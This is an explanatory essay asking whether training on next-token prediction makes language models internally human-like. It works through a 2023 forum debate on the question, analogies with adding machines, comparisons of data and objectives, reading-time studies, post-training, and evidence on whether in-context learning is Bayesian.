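# Does training on next-token prediction give language models human-like internal models?

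## The argument, the objection and what "human-like" can mean

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. Engineers train a neural network on an enormous quantity of writing, nearly all of it by people, adjusting the network until it predicts well. The trained model writes fluent prose, answers questions and makes some mistakes that resemble those psychologists find in people. Whether it also works like a human mind internally is a separate question.

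Some people expect language models to develop internal models deeply similar to ours, because brains also learn by prediction and from much the same world. Others reply that many different mechanisms could produce the same predictions, so a shared way of learning is weak evidence that the resulting mechanisms are alike. The dispute matters in AI safety because a system that reasons as people do would probably plan roughly as people do.

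### How next-token prediction works

Before text reaches a model, a program splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities, which add up to one, are called the predicted distribution.

Suppose a model is given the opening "She put the kettle on the" and assigns a probability of 0.50 to "stove", 0.25 to "hob", and the remaining 0.25 to everything else. The next token in the training text is "hob". The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, which here is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the text had continued with "stove", the loss would have been about 0.69. The loss is zero when the model assigns a probability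 of 1 to the correct token, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose this opening appears many times in the training text, followed by "stove" in 60% of cases and "hob" in 40%. The model's average loss is then 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 1.39, or about 0.97. The best possible prediction, 0.60 for "stove" and 0.40 for "hob", gives an average loss of 0.67. The gap of 0.30 is the KL divergence between the real frequencies and the model's prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Reducing the loss therefore moves the model's predictions towards the frequencies in the text. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

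Training adjusts the network by gradient descent. A large network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each batch of text, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One step might raise the probability of "hob" from 0.25 to 0.27 and lower the loss on that example from 1.39 to 1.31. The program repeats this an enormous number of times over a training run, and nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about kettles into the network.

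A language model computes the probabilities for the next token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer updates the list at every position, partly with information from earlier positions, and the model calculates the probabilities from the last layer's lists. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every text, while the weights stay fixed after training. An internal representation is a pattern in the activations that stands for a feature of the input, such as the subject of the sentence being plural, and that later layers use. A system's internal model is the whole set of representations and computations it uses to make its predictions, as opposed to the predictions themselves.

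Developers call this long first phase pretraining. In post-training, they change the model's behaviour through instruction tuning (further training on example requests with good answers) and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever in the model produced answers that people or automatic checks scored highly. The argument below is mostly about pretraining, though the assistants people chat with have been through both phases.

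### The exchange of April 2023

Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he argued that a plan drawn at random from all plans that could be written down, weighted by length, would very probably kill everyone if it succeeded at a hard enough technological task. He also argued that current machine learning is heading towards systems closer to such random draws than to the plans of brilliant humans. That comparison loses its force if language models come to think as people do, so commenters disputed how alike networks and brains are.

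Quintin Pope, a critic of the post, objected that almost any training process can be described as random sampling under some prior, which is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees data. He thought Bensinger's side had to say which prior networks have, and how it differs from the one in human learning, before it could conclude doom. The commenter dxu asked whether it was enough that the two differ. Pope answered that people's priors also differ without making them alien to each other, and that training on human text gives networks human-like leanings, "at least somewhat". Another participant then proposed a better wording for Bensinger's claim: human biology and culture have shaped the distribution that human plans come from, and big artificial networks lack those shaping features.

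Jacob Cannell took up this last version. He had argued since 2015 that brains and deep learning systems are essentially the same kind of thing. In the thread under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he wrote that language models and human brains learn from "basically the same data with similar training objectives", that both work by approximating Bayesian inference, and that they "thus learn very similar internal functions/models". He added that language models acquire human cognitive biases and limitations, develop human-like abilities as they grow, and are "extremely human, not alien at all". He did not infer that they are safe. As he later pointed out, people are not reliably aligned with other people, so a human-like system could still be dangerous.

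A reply, apparently also from dxu, objected that "This argument proves too much", meaning that the same premises hold in another case where the conclusion is plainly false. The reply's example was a Solomonoff inductor, an ideal and uncomputable predictor that mixes the predictions of all programs consistent with its data. If it were given sensory data from the physical universe and set to predict the next bit, it would satisfy everything Cannell had listed, yet the critic held that we could not conclude that it contains anything like a human's internal model. To establish likeness, the critic argued, one has to investigate the representations in both systems and verify that they are "isomorphic", meaning that they match part for part. The critic had skimmed the papers that Cannell cited in his earlier posts and thought that most of them either claimed less than he needed or didn't justify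 the claim. Skimming is weak support for that judgment, but the demand to compare representations doesn't depend on it.

Cannell answered that such investigation had been under way for more than a decade, and gave sparse coding as an early example. In sparse coding, a network learns to describe each image with only a few active units out of many. When it is trained on photographs of natural scenes, the units learn to respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the first visual area of the cortex do. The critic was not persuaded. Systems that encode information in similar ways need not share concepts, and by "internal representations" the critic had meant the concepts a model learns, whether human thought has counterparts to them, and how closely the two match.

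So the two were partly using one term for different things, and a side discussion had the same problem with the word "alien". Someone asked Cannell whether intelligent aliens from another planet would be stranger than language models, and he said they obviously would. He was then asked about aliens taken as children and raised on Earth with television, video games and the internet. He thought they would be "mostly earthlings in alien bodies", provided that their brains were of comparable size and had evolved in a reasonably parallel way. Asked to rank those children against language models, he declined to call either very alien and said the order would depend on "many cumbersome details". Neither side had a measure of likeness that could settle the question. Pope was more tentative about the narrower question of whether artificial and biological networks tend toward similar solutions. He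 expected a full review to find evidence both ways, with a small or moderate advantage for convergence and unclear implications for alignment.

### The argument as premises

Cannell's sentence packs three premises and a conclusion together.

- P1. Language models and human brains learn from basically the same data.
- P2. They learn under similar objectives, namely to predict what comes next.
- P3. Both learn by approximating Bayesian inference. That is, both start with some weight on each hypothesis and shift weight towards the hypotheses that gave the observed data a higher probability.
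- Conclusion. Therefore they learn very similar internal models.

Each premise is open to doubt, and the words "basically", "similar" and "approximating" are vague. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. P1 to P3 describe how a system learns: what goes in, what training favours, and by what kind of rule the system changes. The conclusion describes what the system has become at the end. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, unstated in Cannell's sentence, that any two systems that satisfy P1 to P3 end up with similar internal models. The Solomonoff inductor is a counterexample to that fourth premise. If it works, it shows that the likeness does not follow from P1 to P3 alone. It does not dispute those three premises or show that language models are unlike people.

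Later in the thread, Cannell gave two further grounds, neither of which follows from P1 to P3. The first is that physics permits only "a narrow pareto efficient solution set". A solution is Pareto efficient when no alternative does better on one count, such as energy, speed or accuracy, without doing worse on another. If few designs for a predictor are efficient, and both evolution and gradient descent find efficient designs, then brains and networks should have similar designs. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* gives a version of this argument. It says that the brain is extremely efficient and that artificial networks optimise too, so one should expect them to converge on brain-like solutions in a similar enough training environment.

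This is a better argument than the three premises alone because it gives a reason why the results should be alike. But a Pareto efficient set can be large, since it contains every design that no other design beats on all counts. A brain runs on about 20 watts with slow cells and has to control a body. A data centre works under very different constraints, so a design that is efficient for one may be wasteful for the other. Anyone who relies on this argument has to show that there are few efficient designs and that chips and neurons face nearly the same constraints.

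The other reason given is that language models are distillations of human brains. Distillation means training one network on the outputs of another. On this view, the likeness comes from copying, so it would not matter much whether the model learned the way the brain did.

### Four senses of "human-like"

"Very similar internal models" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the next.

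- *Behaviour*: the system gives the same outputs as a person for the same inputs.
- *Information*: an observer can recover the same facts from the system's activity as from a brain's.
- *Geometry*: the activity has the same pattern of similarities. Inputs that a brain treats as close together are close together in the system, and inputs far apart in the one are far apart in the other.
- *Algorithm*: the system goes through the same steps of computation.

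Two machines that add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 49 can give the same answers by different methods. The first uses the method children learn at school. It adds the units, carries if they reach ten, then adds the tens and any carry. The second looks up each answer in a table of 2,500 entries, one for each ordered pair of numbers.

In behaviour they are identical. They agree on all 2,500 sums, and nobody who sees only the answers can tell which machine gave them.

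More surprisingly, the two machines are also alike in the information they contain. When they add 47 and 38, an observer can tell from either one that there is a carry. The carrying machine has a cell that holds a 1 when there is a carry and a 0 when there is none. The table machine has no cell reserved for carries, and switches on exactly one of its 2,500 cells. But an observer who knows which cell is on knows both numbers, and can work out from them that 7 + 8 exceeds ten. Only the carrying machine uses the carry, though.

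The two machines differ in their geometry. Suppose the carrying machine has seven cells, for the four digits of the two inputs, the units of the answer, the carry and the tens of the answer. Its states for 47 + 38 and 47 + 39 differ in only two cells, while its states for 47 + 38 and 12 + 20 differ in all seven, so some sums are closer together than others. In the table machine, any two different sums differ in exactly two cells, the one that turns off and the one that turns on, so all sums are equally far apart.

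The two machines also differ in algorithm, but a small change to the table shows that machines can have the same geometry without having the same algorithm. Suppose each table entry stored all seven digits that the carrying machine would have in its cells at the end, and the table machine fetched all seven at once. The pattern of similarities in what it fetches would exactly match the carrying machine's, but it still would not carry. Detecting the difference requires an intervention. If the carry in the carrying machine is changed from 1 to 0 before it adds the tens, 47 + 38 comes out as 75. Making the same change in the rewritten table's output leaves the answer at 85, because the table machine fetched the tens digit together with the carry and does not use the carry to compute it.

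The difference in steps also affects the machines' results for sums outside the range on which they agree. For 50 + 31, the carrying machine proceeds as before and gives 81, but the table has no entry.

The machine that carries resembles a person only in part. People carry between columns, but within a column most adults remember sums such as 7 + 8 instead of working them out in steps, which is something like using a table. Two algorithms are the same only at some level of detail, so anyone who claims that a machine and a person use the same one should say which level they mean. Carrying is also a natural way to do arithmetic with digits, so a machine that carries may resemble us only because it faces the same problem.

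### Which sense each side needs

*LLM cognition is probably not human like* asks whether a person who had to predict the next token would come up with similar probabilities, and for similar reasons, and answers "probably not". Similar probabilities are likeness in behaviour, the first sense, and similar reasons are likeness in algorithm, the last. Cannell needs something close to likeness in algorithm. His conclusion is about internal functions, and elsewhere in the thread he asserts that training data determine the "algorithmic content" of a network. His use of the conclusion also requires it, because Bensinger was worried about tasks harder than any that people have managed, for which there is no human text to match. Agreement on ordinary text, like agreement on sums up to 49, carries over to new cases only if the steps that produce it also carry over.

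Cannell mostly offers the weaker kinds of support. The claim that language models show human cognitive biases is about behaviour, and it needs care. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* points out that people and models both confabulate, have unstable preferences and report unreliably on themselves, but that their patterns of error are not identical and probably have different causes. The claim that language models converge on the representations of the brain's language areas is about information or geometry, depending on the method of comparison. Both claims still provide some evidence about algorithms. The rewritten table is a contrived case, and two systems whose activity has the same geometry over thousands of varied sentences are more likely to share some of their computations than two systems without that similarity. But the step from geometry to algorithm needs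 its own support. The adding machines suggest that somebody has to change a representation and see whether the output changes as it would in a person.

The critic has the easier task, because a single system that satisfies P1 to P3 but computes differently from people is enough to refute the inference. The critic also demands that a model's representations be isomorphic to human ones. Taken literally, this standard is so strict that two people might not meet it. A fairer test would be whether a language model differs from people more than people differ from each other.

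Bensinger's side also has to show that networks and brains differ in algorithm in a way that would affect the plans they produce for unfamiliar tasks. dxu asked whether a difference in inductive bias (whatever makes a learner prefer one solution among the many that fit the data) might be enough by itself to expect different plans. But the adding machines work in very different ways and still always give the same answers between 0 and 49, so an internal difference alone does not establish that the plans would differ.

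## Do people and language models learn from the same data with the same objective?

Cannell's argument starts from the premises that language models and brains learn from basically the same data (P1) and that both learn to predict what comes next (P2). If either premise is false, the argument fails even if its logic is valid.

### The data

People get far less language than models do. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that a typical English-speaking child encounters no more than 100 million words by the age of 12. They compare this with as many as 15 trillion words for Meta's Llama 3 (2024), which is 150,000 times as many. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give a range of 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20, roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times less than the training data of a large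 language model.

The comparison goes the other way if we count sensory input. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig cells, that a human retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bits through one eye by the age of 12. Llama 3's 15 trillion words come to about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, even at a generous 17 bits per word, enough to pick each word from a list of 131,072. By this count, a twelve-year-old has received about ten times as much raw data as Llama 3. But the retina figure is accurate only to within about a factor of ten, and raw bits are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of staring at a wall delivers far more bits than a page of an encyclopedia, but a person learns much less from it because the page condenses what many people took years to find out.

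So "basically the same data" can't mean the same amount or kind of input. It could still mean that people and models learn from the same world, or from the same record people have made of it.

If "the same data" means data from the same world, P1 is true but gives the argument little support, because very different learners can learn from the same world. A dog and its owner do, and so would the Solomonoff inductor in the critic's example.

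If "the same data" means the same written record, the argument has more support, because writers have already chosen what to mention and sorted the world into human concepts. But then P1 is only partly true. During pretraining on text, a model learns only from that record, whereas a child learns a great deal by looking, touching and moving around before it can read.

Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index number in a codebook that speakers share. Text contains the index numbers and the relations among them, but each reader fills in the entries from their own senses. They point to people blind from birth, who learn what animals look like largely from language. Blind people's knowledge of animals' appearance agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but diverges on colour. This is decent evidence that text preserves much of the structure of what people perceive. But a blind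 person also has touch, hearing and a human brain, so we can't infer how much a network with none of these could learn from text alone.

Many systems now also take in images and sound, which brings their data closer in kind to a child's. But they may not use this extra data much. Xie and Alanwar report that models that accept both pictures and text often answer questions about an image without using the image.

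The gap in quantity matters less for some abilities than for others. In the yearly BabyLM Challenge, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, about 40% of them from transcribed speech to children or text meant for children. According to Oh and Linzen, these models still learn robust generalisations about language. A network can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from roughly as many words as a child gets, although the commercial models Cannell wrote about had far more.

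### Does the brain learn by prediction?

There is good evidence that people predict while they read and listen. Oh and Linzen note that people read predictable words faster and that their brains respond less strongly to them. Predictive processing is a family of theories that builds on results like these. In the standard version, each level of the brain's hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below, which passes up only the prediction error. The brain learns by changing its connections to shrink these errors. If this is right, the brain's objective is related to the cross-entropy loss, although it applies to signals at every level and not just to the next word.

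In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people predict upcoming words, using recordings from electrodes in the brains of people listening to a podcast. They reported that brain activity before a word began carried information about that word, as one would expect if listeners were predicting it. But neighbouring words are related, so the activity that "kettle" causes will carry some information about "boils" even in a listener who predicts nothing. And even if listeners do predict, they may have learned the language in some way other than by reducing prediction errors, and then found prediction useful.

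Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth also question whether the resemblance between language models' representations and brain activity is a sign that the two share an objective, as some researchers believe. To predict text well, a model has to find features that are useful for many purposes, such as parts of speech, topics and word meanings. A brain that learned to understand speech with a different objective would need many of the same features, so the resemblance could arise even if brains do not learn by prediction. This removes one of the more popular reasons for believing P2, though P2 could still be true.

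Cannell's own account of the brain involves more than prediction. In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he argued that people learn all their significant mental algorithms. On this view, only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. The rival view, common in evolutionary psychology, is that evolution built many specialised programs into the mind, for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates.

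Cannell's best-known evidence is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex and came to work almost as well as normal visual cortex. Cannell also cites blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and who process these sounds largely in "visual" cortex. He adds that the genome can specify only a limited amount of information, and that a simple learning system is easier for evolution to find than a large set of finished programs.

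These cases are strong evidence that a piece of cortex can take on very different jobs depending on its input, but weaker evidence that little is innate. The same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, which Cannell conceded seems to favour the rival view, and many mammals can walk within hours of birth. The cases also don't show that prediction drives the learning. Cannell defined a universal learning machine by a prior over possible programs, a utility function, and a learning algorithm that keeps improving the machine's programs as measured by that utility function. A language model in pretraining has nothing that corresponds to a utility function over its own actions. His 2015 essay therefore gives a reason to doubt the premise he relied on in 2023.

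Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* that the brain reduces many cost functions (measures of how badly something is going) rather than just one, and that these differ between brain areas and change as a child develops. They suggested that evolution laid out much of the structure in which this learning happens. They argued that even a powerful general-purpose learner would not necessarily learn what an animal needs in the order it needs it. For example, a duckling first stores a template of its parent, then uses it to set goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. Similarly, a brain area that recognises faces might start with a crude built-in rule, such as two dots above a line, and use whatever the rule picks out to learn to recognise faces more precisely.

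They offered these as hypotheses, and some of the cost functions they had in mind are about prediction. But if they are broadly right, humans have no single objective for a language model to share. *Foom & Doom 2* makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning entirely determines the competent behaviour we see from brains. That is compatible with part of the brain learning to predict, since an animal needs good predictions to get rewards. The evidence supports at most a weaker P2, that prediction is one of several objectives that train a brain and the only one that trains a language model during pretraining.

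### When models predict better than people

Suppose P2 is true anyway, and sharing an objective makes systems alike. A model should then become more like a person as it gets better at the objective, at least until it predicts as well as a person does, a point that even small models passed years ago.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people go through passages from the web one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, scored 56%, and a model about a thousandth of its size beat every player. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

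Part of the gap arises because people are not used to thinking in tokens, and it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. But tokens do not seem to explain all of it. In Goldstein's podcast study, which Shlegeris and colleagues cite, the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, while GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was right 36% of the time. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may do better partly because they store more general knowledge than people do.

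In another experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues asked 54 people how much more likely one token was than another and used the answers to estimate their cross-entropy loss. People again did worse than a small version of GPT-2. This comparison is less reliable because the interface offered only eleven possible answers and people are bad at estimating exact probabilities.

People write much better than GPT-2, but they are worse at predicting the next token. The researchers' explanation is that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. People's brains may also make better predictions than people can report, so psychologists often use an indirect measure, the time people spend reading each word.

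The surprisal of a word is a model's loss on that word, so it is high when the model gave the word a low probability. According to surprisal theory, words with higher surprisal take longer to read. To test a model, researchers predict reading times from simple features such as word length, then add the model's surprisals and see how much the prediction improves. The bigger the improvement, the better the model's surprisals fit people's reading times.

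Until about 2022, language models that predicted text better also tended to fit human reading times better, but then the trend reversed. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion weights. The reading times came from 181 people who read short stories word by word and ten people who read newspaper editorials while a camera tracked their eyes. In every family, the smallest model fit the reading times best, and each larger model fit them worse. The larger models were especially prone to underestimate how long people would spend on names.

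Oh and Linzen explain why this might happen. Many readers don't know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so "Tupelo" slows them down, but a large model has been trained on the fact often enough to give the word a high probability. Models also have a nearly perfect memory of the passage in front of them. If a passage repeats, a model gives its words probabilities close to one the second time, while people don't speed up nearly as much as they would if they remembered it word for word. People also have trouble with "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but models predict only mild difficulty.

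None of this refutes P2, because people might be reducing the same loss with less data and a worse memory. But it is a problem for anyone who expects the objective alone to make models human-like. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, cite an earlier result on Pythia, a set of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The models fit reading times best after about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. The fit then declined, so further progress on the objective made the models' predictions less like the readers'.

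### Do the earlier layers fit readers better?

All the surprisals so far came from a model's last layer, which produces its final prediction. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) looked at the earlier layers. It used the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at an intermediate layer straight into next-token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a surprisal for every word at every layer. The paper compared these surprisals from 21 models with 15 sets of human data.

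The earlier layers usually fitted reading times much better than the last ones. For the short stories that people read word by word, the improvement in fit averaged 23.6 in the first fifth of the layers and 7.1 in the last fifth. At their best layers, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones, so the reversal Oh and Schuler found mostly disappeared.

There were exceptions. In the Maze task, readers must choose which of two words continues the sentence, which makes them pay more attention to context. On the same short stories, the improvement for Maze times was 1.6 in the first fifth of the layers and 31.8 in the last fifth, and larger models still fitted worse than smaller ones. Larger models also fitted worse in several of the 13 languages the team tested with multilingual models.

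In 2026 two teams ran stricter tests of whether the layers matter. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer on the same data they used to score it, which can make the result look better than it is. Riccio and Maturo instead measured, for each word, how late in the stack of layers most of the change in the model's surprisal occurred. Across ten models and nearly 82,000 words, people spent longer on words whose surprisal changed late than on other words with the same final surprisal. The effect held up on held-out text, but it was tiny and uneven, and when the researchers treated their eight collections of texts as a sample of all such collections, they could not rule out an average gain of zero. A control with the layers shuffled did worse in seven of the eight collections, which suggests that the order of the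 layers carries some information.

Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, tested 12 newer models, with up to 72 billion weights, on data from people reading English as a second language. They chose an inner layer using eleven texts and tested it on a twelfth. It generally did better than the last layer, but the gains were again small.

The earlier layers therefore probably do fit readers better, if only by a little on new text. It is more doubtful that this makes the models human-like inside. Michaelov and Levy offer a much simpler explanation, that reading times mostly follow basic word statistics. They used n-grams, which are counts of short runs of words, to calculate the surprisal of each word in 55 passages. Surprisals based only on how common a word is, or only on the word before it, matched reading times best, and including more of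 the preceding words made the match worse. Among the Pythia models, the copies whose predictions were most like those simple counts also fitted readers best.

Readers' eyes may move on from a word too soon for the brain to make full use of what came before it. A first look at a word usually lasts less than a quarter of a second, and the brain has to start planning the next eye movement before it has fully worked out what the preceding words mean.

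Kuribayashi and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. They found that the earlier a layer is, the more closely its surprisals follow those of a model that counts pairs of words. Early layers and hurried readers may be alike mainly in that both are sensitive to which words often follow which, as a table of word pairs would be. In the terms used for the adding machines, people and a model stopped at an early layer behave similarly, but this is only weak evidence that they use similar algorithms.

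Quick measures of human reading, such as first looks at a word, fitted models' early layers. Slower measures, such as Maze times and a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word, tended to fit later layers. Perhaps both people and models go from shallow statistics to richer use of context. But Kuribayashi and colleagues could not confirm the pattern when they tried a wider range of measures, and a system could process easy information before hard information without processing either the way people do.

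### What post-training changes

The models in these reading studies had been through pretraining only. P2 is harder to defend for assistants, which have had post-training as well.

In reinforcement learning there is no existing text to match, only a score for what the model itself wrote. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the pretrained model,

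where β sets how much drifting costs. The best solution takes each answer's pretrained probability, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

After perfect pretraining, the model from the kettle example gives "stove" a probability of 0.60 and "hob" 0.40. If the raters prefer British English, so that "hob" earns a reward of 1 and "stove" earns 0, the probability of "hob" rises to about 0.64 with β at 1, and to about 0.83 with β at 0.5. The training text hasn't changed, so the model now predicts it less well. Even with β at 1, its average loss on that text rises from 0.67 to about 0.80.

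Post-training makes a model's learning more like ours in one respect, because brains also learn from rewards. But an infant's rewards come from things like food, warmth and company, while a model's come from ratings of its answers and from checks such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests. The claim that current assistants and people have similar training objectives is therefore true of pretraining at best. How far this matters depends on how much post-training alters a model's internal representations and how much it only changes which of them the model uses. Comparisons with people give mixed evidence. Kuribayashi and colleagues note that in earlier studies instruction tuning had opposite effects on how well models fitted brain recordings and how well they fitted reading behaviour.

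## What approximate Bayesian inference leaves open

Cannell's third premise (P3) is that brains and language models both learn by approximating Bayesian inference. But Bayesian inference is a rule for updating beliefs, so what a learner ends up believing depends partly on what it believed at the start. Two learners that follow the rule perfectly can still disagree forever.

### Bayes' rule and the prior

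A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over a set of hypotheses, its hypothesis class. The weights it gives them after seeing data are its posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data).

Here P(h) is the prior weight of hypothesis h, and P(data | h) is the probability of the data under h. P(data) is the sum of P(data | h) × P(h) over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posterior weights add up to one.

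Suppose a learner reading "She put the kettle on the" thinks the writer is equally likely to be British or American. It expects "hob" from 70% of British writers and 10% of Americans, so it gives "hob" a probability of 0.40. When "hob" appears, the probability that the writer is British rises to 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. If 90% of British writers and 10% of Americans use "bin" for the place they put rubbish, the learner's probability for "bin" later in the text rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Averaging the hypotheses' predictions in this way, weighted by the posterior, gives the posterior predictive distribution, which is the Bayesian counterpart of a language model's next-token probabilities.

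Bayes' rule doesn't supply the prior or the hypothesis class. A learner that started with a 1% probability on "British" would still be below 7% after seeing "hob". A learner whose hypotheses didn't include Australian writers could never assign them any probability, because updating leaves a zero probability at zero.

More data usually narrows such gaps, but not always. Imagine a sealed box containing one of the adding machines from earlier, either the one that carries or the one that looks up answers in a table. The box accepts only numbers from 0 to 49. Ana starts with a weight of 0.9 on the carrying machine and 0.1 on the table, and Ben starts with 0.1 and 0.9. Both hypotheses give the correct answer to every sum a probability of 1. After any sum, Ana's weight on the carrying machine is therefore

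0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9,

and Ben's is still 0.1. They can try all 2,500 sums without either of them moving, and they will predict every answer identically.

Their disagreement starts to matter if someone modifies the box to accept larger numbers. For 50 + 31, Ana gives "81" a probability of 0.9, while Ben gives it 0.1 because the table would have no entry for that sum. Two perfect Bayesians who have agreed on every prediction so far can therefore disagree sharply about the first unfamiliar case, and Bensinger was worried about unfamiliar tasks.

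Some mathematical results guarantee that Bayesians come to agree. The best known is a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose Ana and Ben see the same data, and Ben gives positive probability to every event that Ana does, including events that involve the whole endless sequence of observations. Then Ana can be certain that Ben's predictions about the rest of the sequence will converge to hers.

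For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 50% of the time, and Ana thinks the probability that it's 70% is 0.9, while Ben thinks it's 0.1. At first, Ana gives heads a probability of 0.68 and Ben gives it 0.52. After 100 flips with 70 heads, both give it a probability within 0.001 of 0.70. But if Ana had been certain of 70% and Ben certain of 50%, their predictions would have stayed at 0.70 and 0.50 however many flips they saw.

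However, the theorem guarantees agreement only about predictions, not about hypotheses. Ana and Ben come to agree about the coin itself only because their two hypotheses predict different flips. They also meet the theorem's condition for the sealed box, but they never come closer to agreeing about what is inside it. The theorem also assumes that both learners see the same data, which people and language models do not, and it gives no limit on how long agreement will take.

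### Are language models Bayesian within a prompt?

A language model can adapt to its prompt, the text it is given, without any change to its weights. If the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then begins "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Researchers call this in-context learning, and most tests of whether language models are Bayesian are about it.

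In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave a theoretical reason to expect in-context learning to approximate Bayesian inference. They assumed that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines how likely each token is to follow the ones before it. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from the preceding text. The examples in a prompt also provide evidence about the concept. As the number of examples n grows, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks like e^(−rn). If r is 0.5, ten examples cut this relative weight to less than 1% of its starting value.

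This works only if r is positive, which is a real restriction because prompts are unlike ordinary text. For example, biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each example must therefore carry more information about the concept than the unusual format obscures. The prior must also give some weight to the right concept.

The proof assumes that the model predicts its training text perfectly, so it applies to any perfect predictor of that text, whatever its internal workings. In experiments on small artificial datasets, Xie and colleagues found in-context learning both in transformers, the design behind today's language models, and in LSTMs, an older design that reads tokens one at a time into a running memory. Larger models also learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

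*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) found that small transformers, with two to three million weights, can carry out Bayesian updates on well-specified problems with a known exact answer. This shows that the architecture is capable of Bayesian updating, but a large model trained on the web might still do something else.

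Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a failure that no choice of prior could explain. Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a coin and predicts flip 51. It then makes up flips 51 to 99 itself and predicts flip 100, and we average that prediction over many made-up sequences. If the order of the flips carries no information, a Bayesian's prediction for flip 51 must equal its average prediction for flip 100, because made-up flips add no information about the coin. This equality is called the martingale property. Bruno de Finetti proved that learners who treat the order as irrelevant are exactly those who behave as if they had a prior over the coin's bias. All of them have the martingale property, so a learner without it is not Bayesian about such coins under any prior.

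Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models extended a sequence of 50 coin flips by 25, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they extended it by 100, more models fell outside that range. The models did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

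This is strong evidence against exact Bayesian inference about coins, but P3 is only the claim that the inference is approximate. The models' predictions may also have reflected hypotheses that weren't in the researchers' analysis, such as that a person had invented the flips, or that the list was about to turn into something else. A 1% chance at each flip that the list turns into something else becomes a 63% chance over 100 flips, which is one reason Falck and colleagues put more trust in short sequences.

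Any consistent set of predictions is Bayesian under some hypothesis class. The class could contain just one hypothesis, that the data will follow exactly the probabilities the predictor gives, so the predictor would never have anything to update. Calling a learner "approximately Bayesian" therefore rules something out only if we say which hypotheses it is supposed to have.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tried a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 answer the same question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Any Bayesian's average probabilities would be stable like this, but a non-Bayesian's might be too. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right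 50% of the time with this procedure and 78% of the time when asked only once. Accuracy returned to 78% when the researchers started the list with five answers the model had given independently.

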